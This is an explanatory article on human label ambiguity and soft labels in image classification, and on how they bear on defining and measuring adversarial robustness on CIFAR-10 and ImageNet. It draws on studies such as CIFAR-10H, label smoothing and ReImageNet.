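# Human label ambiguity and soft labels in judging whether an adversarial example is valid

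## Why a valid attack needs an agreed label

An image classifier takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Researchers measure its accuracy as the share of test images on which its answer matches the gold label, the single class that the dataset records as correct. An adversarial example is an image that someone has made or chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong while people would get it right. This definition assumes that the image has a right answer, so if people are split between cat and dog, it is unclear whether a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" has made a mistake, and therefore whether the attack that caused the switch has succeeded.

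Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. In the usual test, an attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, a limit that researchers write as 8/255. That is about 3% of the range, but the attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in an image at once.

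*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks classifiers under this limit by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 ranked models. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of untouched CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 75.28% after the attack. So the attack changes the model's answer from right to wrong on about 18 of every 100 images, provided that the gold label was the right answer before the attack and remains so after it.

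The pixel limit is supposed to guarantee that the label still holds after the attack. Croce and colleagues took their limits from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label "should stay the same". That is an assumption about how people would label the altered images, and AutoAttack doesn't test it on people. The limit also doesn't make the changes invisible. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers spotted altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255. However, people can notice the noise and still choose the same label.

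Unrestricted attacks drop the limit on how much an image's pixels may change. The attacker may recolour an image, rotate it, or generate a new one from scratch. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign made to fool a car's vision system. Its lettering and size can differ from any existing sign, as long as people still recognise it as a stop sign. Earlier attacks made small changes to a labelled image and kept its label. A generated image has no labelled original, so people have to judge its class. Song and colleagues asked five paid online workers about each image and took the majority answer, with an "N/A" button for images that fitted no class. They used digits and faces, partly because workers find these less ambiguous than CIFAR-10 images. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted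 Adversarial Examples*, also relied on human judges, and counted an attack only if the judges were unanimous.

### Two definitions of robust error

Which label should the classifier's answer match, the one that belonged to the original image or the one that the attacked image now deserves? Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found both in use and wrote them out. Let x be the original image, x′ the attacked image, h(x′) the classifier's answer to it, and c(x) and c(x′) the correct classes of the two images. An attack within the limit then succeeds

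- under the original-label definition, if h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- under the attacked-image definition, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Robust error is the probability that a randomly drawn test image has at least one x′ within the limit that meets the chosen condition. (The literature has several names for the pair. Diochnos and colleagues write "corrupted instance" and "error region"; *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) has "constant-in-the-ball" and "exact-in-the-ball".)

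Take an original image of a cat and a classifier that answers either "cat" or "dog":

| What people see in the attacked image | Classifier's answer | Error by the original label? | Error by the attacked image's label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | no | no |
| cat | dog | yes | yes |
| dog | dog | yes | no |
| dog | cat | no | yes |

The two definitions agree as long as people still see a cat in the attacked image. If people see a dog instead, the answer "dog" is correct under the attacked-image definition but an error under the original-label definition, and the reverse is true of "cat". More generally, the definitions are equivalent if c(x′) = c(x) for every image x′ the attacker can reach. If the attacker can reach even one image with a different correct class, a perfect classifier, with h = c everywhere, has no robust error under the attacked-image definition but has one under the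 original-label definition because it reports the new class. The definitions therefore coincide for every classifier only when attacks preserve the label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity".

They preferred the attacked-image definition for this reason, but in practice most work uses the original-label definition because it is easier to apply. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) notes that it requires only a label that the dataset already contains. The attacked-image definition is "typically not measurable", in the words of *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), because nobody has labelled the attacked images. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) takes a third approach and defines "adversarial" to exclude any change that alters the true label, but somebody still has to find out which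 changes do.

The gap between the definitions can be very large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that make people read a different digit. In one case they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They counted a label as changed when more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on a new one. When they edited the digits by hand and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, 88% of the attempts succeeded. They then tested these images on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within that limit could move its answer away from the gold label. The classifier agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The guarantee held, so the classifier kept answering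 "3" after the 3 had become a 5.

The experiment shows that a perturbation can change an image's label within a limit that researchers had treated as safe. It does not establish how often this happens on CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255, because its limit of 0.4 is nearly thirteen times as large and a few strokes are enough to turn one digit into another.

### Four causes of disagreement

Both definitions treat c as a function that assigns each image exactly one class. Tramèr and colleagues included a "garbage class" for images in which people can see no valid class, but they did not account for images with two valid classes. People give an image more than one class for at least four reasons.

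An image that shows several objects may be a multi-label image, meaning that more than one class in the dataset is correct for it. If a photograph of a desk shows a laptop and a coffee mug, and the dataset has a class for each, two careful people can choose different labels and both be right. Multi-label images are a familiar problem in ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

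An image may show an object unclearly. A small furry animal at the far end of a garden at dusk is either a cat or a dog, but the picture lacks the detail to show which. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes a photograph of people in white coats who may be physicians or laboratory workers. Looking more closely does not help, because the photograph leaves out the information needed to decide.

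The classes themselves may overlap. Someone who sees a pickup clearly can still hesitate between "automobile" and "truck" because either word could describe it.

Finally, the annotator, the person who supplies the label, may be careless or uninformed. For example, a tired worker might click "frog" for a clear picture of a horse, or someone who has never heard of a heron might guess its name.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make similar distinctions, based on a review of 132 publications and ten interviews with people who had run or done annotation work. They use "error" when annotators did not follow their instructions, "ambiguity" when the instructions do not determine an answer, and "impossibility" when the data do not determine one. In their terms, the dusk animal is a case of impossibility and the pickup is a case of ambiguity, as is the desk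 if nobody told the annotators which object to name. They add two further sources of disagreement, the annotator's personal values and identity, which matter less for naming objects. Retraining or removing annotators helps with error but not with a badly defined class or a blurred photograph. Yet according to research cited in the paper, managers of annotation projects often treat all low agreement as error and refuse to pay the workers concerned.

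Averaging corrects careless errors because stray clicks scatter over the ten classes, and with enough votes the right class outnumbers them. Shared ignorance is harder to remove, since if most people mistake a heron for a stork, more votes only reinforce the mistake. For the desk with the laptop and mug, the dusk animal and the pickup, extra votes give a more precise estimate of the split but don't remove it. Taking the majority label in such a case discards the fact that another answer is also correct or cannot be ruled out, which must be considered before a robustness test counts that answer as wrong. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) make the statistical version of this point in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, where they show that the most common label is an adequate substitute for the full set of answers only if every other class has probability zero.

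The share of disagreement that is genuine rather than error varies with the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on language data, cites an estimate that more than 30% of the examples in two collections of human preferences between texts contained disagreement, and that error explained fewer than a quarter of those. These proportions do not carry over to images, because choosing between texts depends more on taste than telling cats from dogs does.

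### Soft labels, entropy and total variation distance

Researchers can record how people's answers were distributed, rather than only the most common answer, by using a soft label. A soft label gives each class a probability, here estimated from the share of people who chose it. Suppose seven out of ten people label a photograph "cat" and three label it "dog". The gold label would be "cat", while the soft label would be 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and zero for every other class.

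Entropy measures how spread out such a vote is. Multiply each share by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two classes has 1 bit, and an even split over all ten CIFAR-10 classes has about 3.3 bits.

Total variation distance compares two votes. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, so it runs from 0 for identical votes to 1 for votes with no class in common. Say that an attacker alters the photograph and ten people now answer "cat" three times and "dog" seven times:

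½ × (|0.7 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.7|) = 0.4.

Four of the ten votes have moved from cat to dog, which changes the majority answer. The entropy is 0.88 bits both before and after the attack because the votes still split seven to three, so anyone who tracked entropy alone would miss the change.

Both numbers are calculated from people's votes, and small votes are imprecise. If 70% of all people would say "cat", a sample of ten will typically miss that share by 14 or 15 percentage points, and a sample of fifty by six or seven. When few people vote, a small distance between two votes may therefore be due to chance. The wording of the question can also affect the result. Parrish and colleagues showed 19 people a photograph of a red-breasted flycatcher and asked whether the label "bird" applied; 32% said yes and 63% were unsure. They told a separate group of 14 that a program had found no bird and asked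 whether the program was right, and 93% said the picture did show a bird. A soft label also does not record why people disagreed. The desk, the dusk animal and the pickup could all produce the same even vote, although both answers are true of the desk and only one is true of the animal.

Such splits are easy to find when people look for them. Parrish and colleagues found no two-thirds majority for "yes" or "no" in 38.5% of 10,668 pairs of an image and a proposed label. Contestants had picked all the pairs because they expected a classifier to fail on them, so the figure can't be used to estimate disagreement in ordinary test sets.

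### Ambiguity before and after an attack

People may disagree about how to label an image before it is attacked, or they may start to disagree because of the attacker's changes. These are separate problems, and evidence about one cannot be used as evidence about the other.

Suppose people split five to five between cat and dog on an untouched photograph whose gold label is "cat". An attacker adds faint noise, and the classifier's output changes from "cat" to "dog". People still split five to five, so the total variation distance between the two sets of votes is zero. The attack is successful by the original label, although "dog" was as good an answer as "cat" from the start. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) exclude such images when they define an unrestricted adversarial example. They assume that the original has exactly one correct label, since an attacker could otherwise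 claim success merely by "forcing the model to output another valid label". Votes on the untouched images can show whether real test images meet this assumption. Peterson and colleagues collected about fifty votes per image for the CIFAR-10 test set in a dataset called CIFAR-10H.

Those votes can't reveal the opposite case, in which all ten people see a cat in the original but only five still do after the attack. To detect that, researchers must show people the attacked image. Fazlija and colleagues require that the most common human answer be the same for both images. This rules out a change from cat to dog, but it allows votes for "cat" to fall from ten to six, a distance of 0.4, after which four people in ten would agree with the classifier's supposedly wrong answer.

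Collecting such votes takes money and time. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) distinguishes changes that alter people's answer from changes that don't, but it rules out asking people during training and uses the prediction of the classifier being trained as a proxy for their answer. This proxy may be adequate for building a defence, but using it as evidence of what people see would be circular.

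An attack can also remove ambiguity. If annotators split five to five on a photograph before the attack but all see a dog afterward, the entropy of their votes drops from 1 bit to 0. "Dog" is now correct, but it still counts as an error because the gold label is the other class. An image generated from scratch has no earlier votes to compare with, so any disagreement is about the image the attacker chose to submit. Searching for images that a classifier gets wrong can also favor images that people find hard to name.

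## Fifty human labels per image in CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues measured how people disagree about test images that have not been attacked. They hired 2,571 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each worker 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 20 from each class. Workers saw each image surrounded by the ten class names and clicked one. The researchers asked them to answer quickly and accurately but set no time limit. They also shuffled the positions of the names, so a habit of clicking in one corner would not always favour the same class.

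An obvious picture appeared every 20 images as an attention check. The researchers discarded the answers of 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. The other 2,557 workers supplied 511,400 judgments, an average of 51 per image, with a range of 47 to 63. Each worker earned $1.50 for about 15 minutes, so wages totaled roughly $3,900.

CIFAR-10H uses CIFAR-10 images partly because their quality is poor. On sharp photographs of distinct objects, people make so few errors that a modest number of answers per image would show hardly any variation. They disagree more often on images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 also contains many images near the border between two classes, which more carefully curated datasets leave out. The amount of disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore can't be used to estimate the amount in larger photographs.

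The workers also saw slightly different images from those given to a classifier. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, followed the original procedure in enlarging each image to 160 by 160 pixels with a smoothing filter, which they note removes some of the ambiguity.

CIFAR-10H workers mostly agreed on the labels. Collins and colleagues found that the average worker chose the gold label 95% of the time, and that the votes fell on only two classes for about 77% of the images. Peterson and colleagues found most of the uncertainty in about 30% of the images. For the remaining 70% or so, it is fairly safe to assume that each image has one right label before an attack. The votes can also be used to measure the uncertainty of the more ambiguous images, as *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) does with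 its label uncertainty score.

### No button for "cannot tell"

The workers had to choose one of ten classes. They could not answer "none of these" or "I can't tell", which affects how to interpret both unanimous and split votes.

Collins and colleagues give an extreme example in which every worker is 51% sure that an image shows one class and 49% sure that it shows another. All of them click the first class, so the soft label gives that class a probability of 100%, even though each worker found the two classes almost equally likely. A unanimous vote in CIFAR-10H means that everybody had the same best guess, possibly with very little confidence.

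An even split is just as hard to interpret. Half of the workers may have been sure of "cat" and the other half sure of "dog", or all of them may have been unable to tell and clicked at random. If a classifier answers "dog", half of the workers would call that a mistake in the first case, but none of them could in the second.

To recover this information, Collins and colleagues asked 248 people on Prolific, another online labour platform, about 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They picked most of the images because the CIFAR-10H votes on them were divided. Each person named the most probable class and its probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked every class the image definitely did not show. Some images that had received nearly all their CIFAR-10H votes for "automobile" now had some probability on "truck". The entropies of the two sets of labels correlated at about 0.6, so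 the two sets match broadly, but far from perfectly, on which images are hard.

The new labels, called CIFAR-10S, need only about six people per image, but each answer takes a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a click in CIFAR-10H. Six detailed answers take about 192 seconds of human time per image, compared with about 92 seconds for 51 clicks.

### Sampling error of 51 votes

Even if the forced choice captured people's views perfectly, 51 voters are a sample. If a share p of all possible voters would choose a class, the share among n voters will typically miss p by

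√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an evenly divided image, p is 0.5 and n is 51, so the standard error is √(0.25/51) ≈ 0.07. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.64, using a 95% range. The error shrinks as agreement grows, falling to about 0.04 at p = 0.9.

About 50 labels per image are enough to separate a clear image from a contested one, but not always to show which class most people would choose. If 60% of people would say "cat" and 40% "dog", a group of 51 will favor "dog" about 7% of the time. A vote can also be unanimous when a minority of people would disagree. If about 6% of people would choose another class, there is a 5% chance that none of the 51 voters will choose it.

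These figures apply to a single image. Errors in individual votes largely cancel out when researchers average over thousands of images, as they do in training a classifier.

### Training classifiers on the votes

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its answer is the class with the highest one. In ordinary training, a program adjusts the classifier to reduce −log q(gold), where q(gold) is the probability it gives to the gold label. Peterson and colleagues start from what training is for, which is a low loss on the label that a person would give to a new image. If people choose class c with probability p(c), the expected loss is the average over their possible answers:

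−Σ p(c) log q(c), with the sum running over all classes.

This quantity is the cross-entropy between the human answers and the classifier's. Training on gold labels sets p to 1 for the gold class and 0 for all others. Peterson and colleagues instead set p for each class to its share of the human votes.

The photograph that 70% of people call "cat" and 30% call "dog" has the gold label "cat". One classifier gives cat 99% and dog 1%, and another gives them 70% and 30%. Both answer "cat", so their accuracy is the same. The gold-label loss is 0.01 nats for the first classifier and 0.36 for the second, so ordinary training favours the overconfident one. Measured against the human votes, the losses are 1.39 and 0.61, so the second classifier does better. Its loss of 0.61 nats (0.88 bits) is the entropy of the votes, which is the lowest loss possible, and a classifier reaches it only when its probabilities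 equal the vote shares.

Peterson and colleagues tested the idea on eight network designs that were common at the time, from the older VGG to Shake-Shake, the most accurate of the eight. They trained each design from scratch ten times with gold labels and ten times with human soft labels. Each run used 9,000 of the CIFAR-10H images, with a different tenth left out each time. Because they had trained on the CIFAR-10 test set, they tested on the 50,000 images of the official training set. They also tested on sets of photographs that were progressively less like CIFAR-10. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, had gazelles and ibexes in place of deer and zebras in place of horses.

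Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far. These gains are small, but accuracy rose for every classifier design on every test set, so a fluke is unlikely. Cross-entropy against the gold labels fell much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far, mainly because classifiers trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

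Would any soft label have done this, or does it matter that the votes came from people? For this question Peterson and colleagues took classifiers that had already learned from the 50,000 training images and continued their training on the 9,000 with different kinds of label:

- gold labels;
- *mixup*, a technique that blends two images and blends their gold labels in the same proportion;
- class-level soft labels, which give all cats the same average cat vote, all dogs the same average dog vote, and so on;
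- the human soft label of each image;
- a single class drawn at random from the image's human votes, with a new draw at each pass through the data.

The table averages their results over the eight designs. Lower numbers are better. The second column compares the classifiers' probabilities with human votes on images held out of training. The third compares them with gold labels on about 2,000 newer photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

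| Labels in the extra training | Cross-entropy with human votes | Cross-entropy with gold labels, newer photographs |
|---|---|---|
| gold | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| mixup | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| class-level soft labels | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| human soft label of each image | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| one human vote per pass | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Votes on individual images clearly help a classifier predict how people will divide over other images. On the newer photographs, though, class-level labels do almost as well as image-level ones. Most of the gain on those photographs comes from learning which classes people generally confuse, rather than from knowing that a particular cat looks like a dog.

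The researchers also tested whether soft labels made by models could replace human ones. They averaged the predictions of all eight classifiers before the extra training and compared the result with the human votes. The cross-entropy was 0.41, better than any of the eight alone but worse than a single classifier trained on the votes. This comparison puts the eight at a slight disadvantage, since they had not been trained on the additional 9,000 images. Higher accuracy did not bring a closer match with people, as Shake-Shake was not among the best three of the eight at predicting human votes.

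### The adversarial test

"Human uncertainty makes classification more robust" supports the claim in its title partly with results on unfamiliar photographs and partly with a short test of two attacks. Both attacks use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would increase the classifier's loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this direction once and moves every value by the full permitted amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the direction after each one. Peterson and colleagues tried limits from 4/255 to 8/255, found no significant differences, and reported results for 4/255, half the limit in the usual test. They scored the classifiers' answers against the gold labels.

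The table shows the results after FGSM, starting with the design that gained the most accuracy from human labels.

| Network design | Accuracy, gold labels | Accuracy, human labels | Difference in points | Cross-entropy, gold labels | Cross-entropy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (preactivation) | 17% | 29% | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
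| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Training on human labels raised accuracy for five designs, lowered it for two and left one unchanged. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to about 25%. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for the classifiers trained on gold labels and to 1% for those trained on human labels.

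Training on human labels made almost no difference to robust accuracy. A classifier that gets 99 of 100 images wrong at 4/255 has no useful protection, and the best model on RobustBench gets three-quarters of images right at twice that limit. Peterson and colleagues point instead to the loss, which rose more slowly under PGD and levelled off sooner in classifiers trained on human labels. They take this to mean that an attacker must work much harder to defeat such a classifier.

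But the loss measures confidence as well as correctness. A classifier that gives the gold class a probability of 0.4% has a loss of about 5.5, and one that gives it 6% has a loss of about 2.8, though both are wrong. Training on soft labels makes a classifier's probabilities less extreme, so its loss stays lower when an attack succeeds. A classifier that ignored the image and gave every class 10% would have a loss of 2.3, lower than the average of 2.8 for the classifiers trained on human labels under FGSM.

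Collins and colleagues later repeated the FGSM test at the same limit, and one of their controls suggests that much of the effect does not depend on human perception. They trained three network designs on about 7,000 images and varied the labels of only 900. With gold labels on those 900 images, the loss under attack was 15.5. With human votes from CIFAR-10H it was 8.8, and with uniform labels, which carry no information about the image, it was 10.2. These averages are very uncertain, but taken at face value, the uniform labels produced more than three-quarters of the improvement seen with human votes. They also tried PGD but left it out because the measurements were "unstable".

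### Soft labels can hide the gradient

An attack such as FGSM or PGD can fail because no harmful change exists within the limit, or because the gradient points it in an unhelpful direction. The second case, called gradient masking, makes a classifier look robust until someone attacks it another way.

Most of the evidence on soft labels and masking comes from label smoothing, which involves no human votes. It takes a fixed amount of probability from the gold class and spreads it evenly over all classes. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that this generally improved robustness against FGSM and three other attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) first reported even more striking results, then showed why they were misleading.

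They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with very strong smoothing, which left 19% on the gold class and put 9% on each of the others. At 8/255, its accuracy was about 75% under a PGD attack with 20 steps. The same network without smoothing scored 0%. Other attacks then gave a very different picture:

| Attack at 8/255 | Label smoothing | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 67.2% | 56.9% |
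| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD-type attack aimed at each wrong class in turn | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| One of the four attacks in AutoAttack | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD-type attack from many varied starting points | 0.2% | 49.1% |

Adversarial training uses images that an attack alters during training. A classifier trained this way has about the same accuracy under every strong attack. With label smoothing, accuracy rose when the PGD attack took 20 steps instead of 10. A longer search should find at least as many errors, so this rise is a typical sign that the attack is following misleading gradients.

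Fu and colleagues trace the problem to the scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Training on gold labels always rewards a wider gap between the right class's score and the others. Smoothing adds a penalty on that gap, and at the strongest setting the scores shrank from a range of about −5 to 15 to a range of about −0.1 to 0.7. When scores vary this little, the step that lowers the right class's score most may not lead towards any wrong answer. Attacks can still find a wrong answer if they start from a different point, take larger steps, or don't use the smoothed classifier's gradient. When Fu and colleagues made adversarial images with PGD on an ordinary network and passed them to the smoothed one, it classified only 8% correctly, compared with 85% for the adversarially trained classifier.

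False robustness seems less likely with CIFAR-10H, because human votes soften labels much less. On average they move about 5% of the probability away from the gold class, while Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect against PGD only when smoothing redistributed more than 30%. Ordinary PGD also defeated Peterson and colleagues' classifiers almost completely, which left little false robustness for a better attack to expose. Masking may still explain the higher accuracy under FGSM and the slower rise in loss under PGD. Testing this would require passing adversarial images from other networks to classifiers trained on human labels, or attacking those classifiers from many starting points. Peterson and colleagues report neither test.

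Soft labels can accompany real robustness when combined with adversarial training. In *LTD*, Chen and Lee (2021) used soft labels from an ordinary classifier to train a second one, partly on attacked images. The second classifier reached 58.19% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data. On ImageNet, the method gained about four percentage points over earlier results with the same network design. They kept the labels only mildly soft because defensive distillation, an earlier method with much softer labels, suffered from gradient masking. This problem can occur even with adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes an adversarially trained classifier that looked better under PGD because label smoothing masked its gradients, though it also reports that moderate smoothing can help. It is unknown whether human votes would work better here than model-made labels, since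 neither Peterson and colleagues nor Collins and colleagues tried adversarial training.

### Corrected labels or soft labels

Another difficulty with the original experiments is that fifty votes can correct a wrong gold label as well as soften it. Peterson and colleagues compared classifiers trained on soft labels with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's gold labels, including any wrong ones, so the gain in accuracy may come partly from corrected labels and partly from soft ones.

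In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) avoided this by taking both kinds of label from the same votes. They trained one classifier on the full distribution of votes and another on the majority answer. They selected 1,103 CIFAR-10H images to cover the whole range from agreement to disagreement, so contested images make up a far larger share than in the full dataset. They used a pretrained network to turn the images into numerical features and trained only a small classifier on those features.

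Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with soft labels, a difference well within chance. Soft labels did improve the match with human votes, lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.596 to 0.406. This divergence is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, so it is 0 for a perfect match. The correlation between the classifier's entropy and that of the voters rose from 0.353 to 0.493, so the classifier was more often unsure about the images that divided people. Singh and colleagues list "improved robustness" among their findings, but this refers to longer training without overfitting, not to attacks.

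Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured the two effects separately on handwritten digits. They used about 3,000 images from MNIST and 2,500 from Ambiguous-MNIST, where a generative model blends two digits and an MNIST classifier supplies the label. They deliberately included many hard images from both. Their 480 annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and an image could also be none of them. An "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes", so an annotator who answered "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributed two-thirds of a vote to 4 and one-third to 9.

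The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels, and scored them against the new majority. On MNIST images where annotators disagreed, the new majority labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points, and soft labels added another 0.9 to 4.9. On blended images where all annotators agreed, the new majority labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, and soft labels added 4 to 7.

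Correction therefore matters most where the original labels are bad. If the gold labels of CIFAR-10 are about as reliable as those of MNIST, correction explains little of Peterson and colleagues' gain. But Singh and colleagues removed the correction on CIFAR-10 images and found no gain in accuracy. The two results can be reconciled, because Singh and colleagues used a small set and a network that already had good features, but a benefit of one percentage point is clearly not reliable.

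The evidence is much stronger for an effect on calibration, which is how well a classifier's predicted probabilities match the outcomes. On contested MNIST images, Pavlovic and colleagues' best network diverged from the human votes by 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Every network showed the same pattern on both collections.

In this study, the best network trained on model-made labels matched the synthetic label on 88% of the contested blended images but the human majority on only 56%. Its confidence during training was almost unrelated to human doubt. These results are evidence against one way of generating labels, and Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether better methods would match people more closely. They also warn against extending their results from digits to natural photographs. A smaller check on CIFAR-10S, which they regard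 as preliminary, showed a similar pattern in the training behaviour of four networks.

### How many labels an image needs

Pavlovic and colleagues used about six annotators per image and concluded that better calibration does not require fifty. Collins and colleagues similarly found that photograph classifiers trained on six detailed answers per image performed about as well as those trained on 51 clicks. Annotators in both studies could express doubt, so neither study shows that six forced choices would be enough. Still, training does not depend heavily on the number of votes for any one image. In Peterson and colleagues' experiments, a single randomly drawn vote per pass worked as well as the full soft label, because the draws average out to the same target over many passes and thousands of images.

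Six forced-choice votes per image can help train a classifier, but they are too few to establish that a particular test image has one right answer. If people are evenly divided between two labels, the typical error in each label's share of six votes is 0.20, nearly three times the error with 51 votes. Even if 39% of people would not choose the most common label, there is a 5% chance that all six voters choose it.

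Comparing an image before and after an attack is harder still, because both votes contain sampling error. If the attack changes nothing and people remain evenly split between cat and dog, two separate groups of 51 voters will still differ by a total variation distance of about 0.08 on average, and two groups of six by about 0.23. With 51 votes on each version of an evenly split image, a conventional statistical test (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection) detects only shifts of about 0.27 or more. To detect a shift of 0.1 with the same reliability, researchers would need nearly 400 votes on each version. They need fewer to measure only the average shift over many images, provided they subtract the distance expected from chance alone.

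## ImageNet images with several correct labels or none

With 1,000 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, ImageNet contains many more photographs that fit two or more classes. Researchers usually test classifiers on its 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, because the labels of the official test set are not public. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 from scratch and named the result ReImageNet. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3% of the images are multi-label, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. These groups overlap:

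| Correct classes in ReImageNet | Images whose original label is correct | Images whose original label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| more than one | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| none | – | 1,886 |

Researchers testing robustness normally assume that an unmodified image has exactly one correct class and that its label in the dataset is correct. Volkov and colleagues counted 28,685 images (57%) that meet both conditions. The real share is lower because the annotators chose a single label where two classes mean the same thing. For example, a photograph of a laptop can count as having one correct class even though ImageNet has both "laptop" and "notebook".

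One photograph with the gold label "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a hooded sweatshirt, each of which has its own ImageNet class. Another, labelled "pier", also shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. In roughly 900 of the multi-label images, all the labels describe the same object. For example, a woollen cardigan fits both "cardigan" and "wool".

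### How the annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50. They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that an annotator could study easily confused ones together. Before labelling a class, the annotator looked through its images, wrote a working definition in a shared table and settled doubtful cases with the researchers. Some class names were misleading. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain spikes of grain, but most of its pictures show corn on the cob and other forms of maize.

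Annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it a class. Software suggested up to five boxes and listed the 20 classes that the OpenCLIP model ranked as most likely, with example pictures of each. Annotators could reject the suggestions, mark an object as "not sure", or record that the image showed no ImageNet class.

The researchers planned to write the guidelines once, but new problems kept forcing changes. At first, annotators had to label every visible object. Some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Under the revised rule, annotators labelled objects that stood out at first glance. Other questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, led to more rules partway through.

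A second pass, still under way when the paper appeared, applies the finished guidelines to images that already have labels. The annotators now see suggestions from multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures. The same group had tested this kind of help in Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. In that study, annotators re-examined difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with their labels. In about half of the cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. Careful first-round labels still contained errors, but the model's answers were not reliable enough to replace the annotators.

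ReImageNet has limits that matter in robustness tests. All seven annotators share a European background, which may affect how they label objects such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. A wrong class definition in the shared table affects every image of that class. The suggestions may also have biased annotators towards models' answers, which would make classifiers look slightly better than they are.

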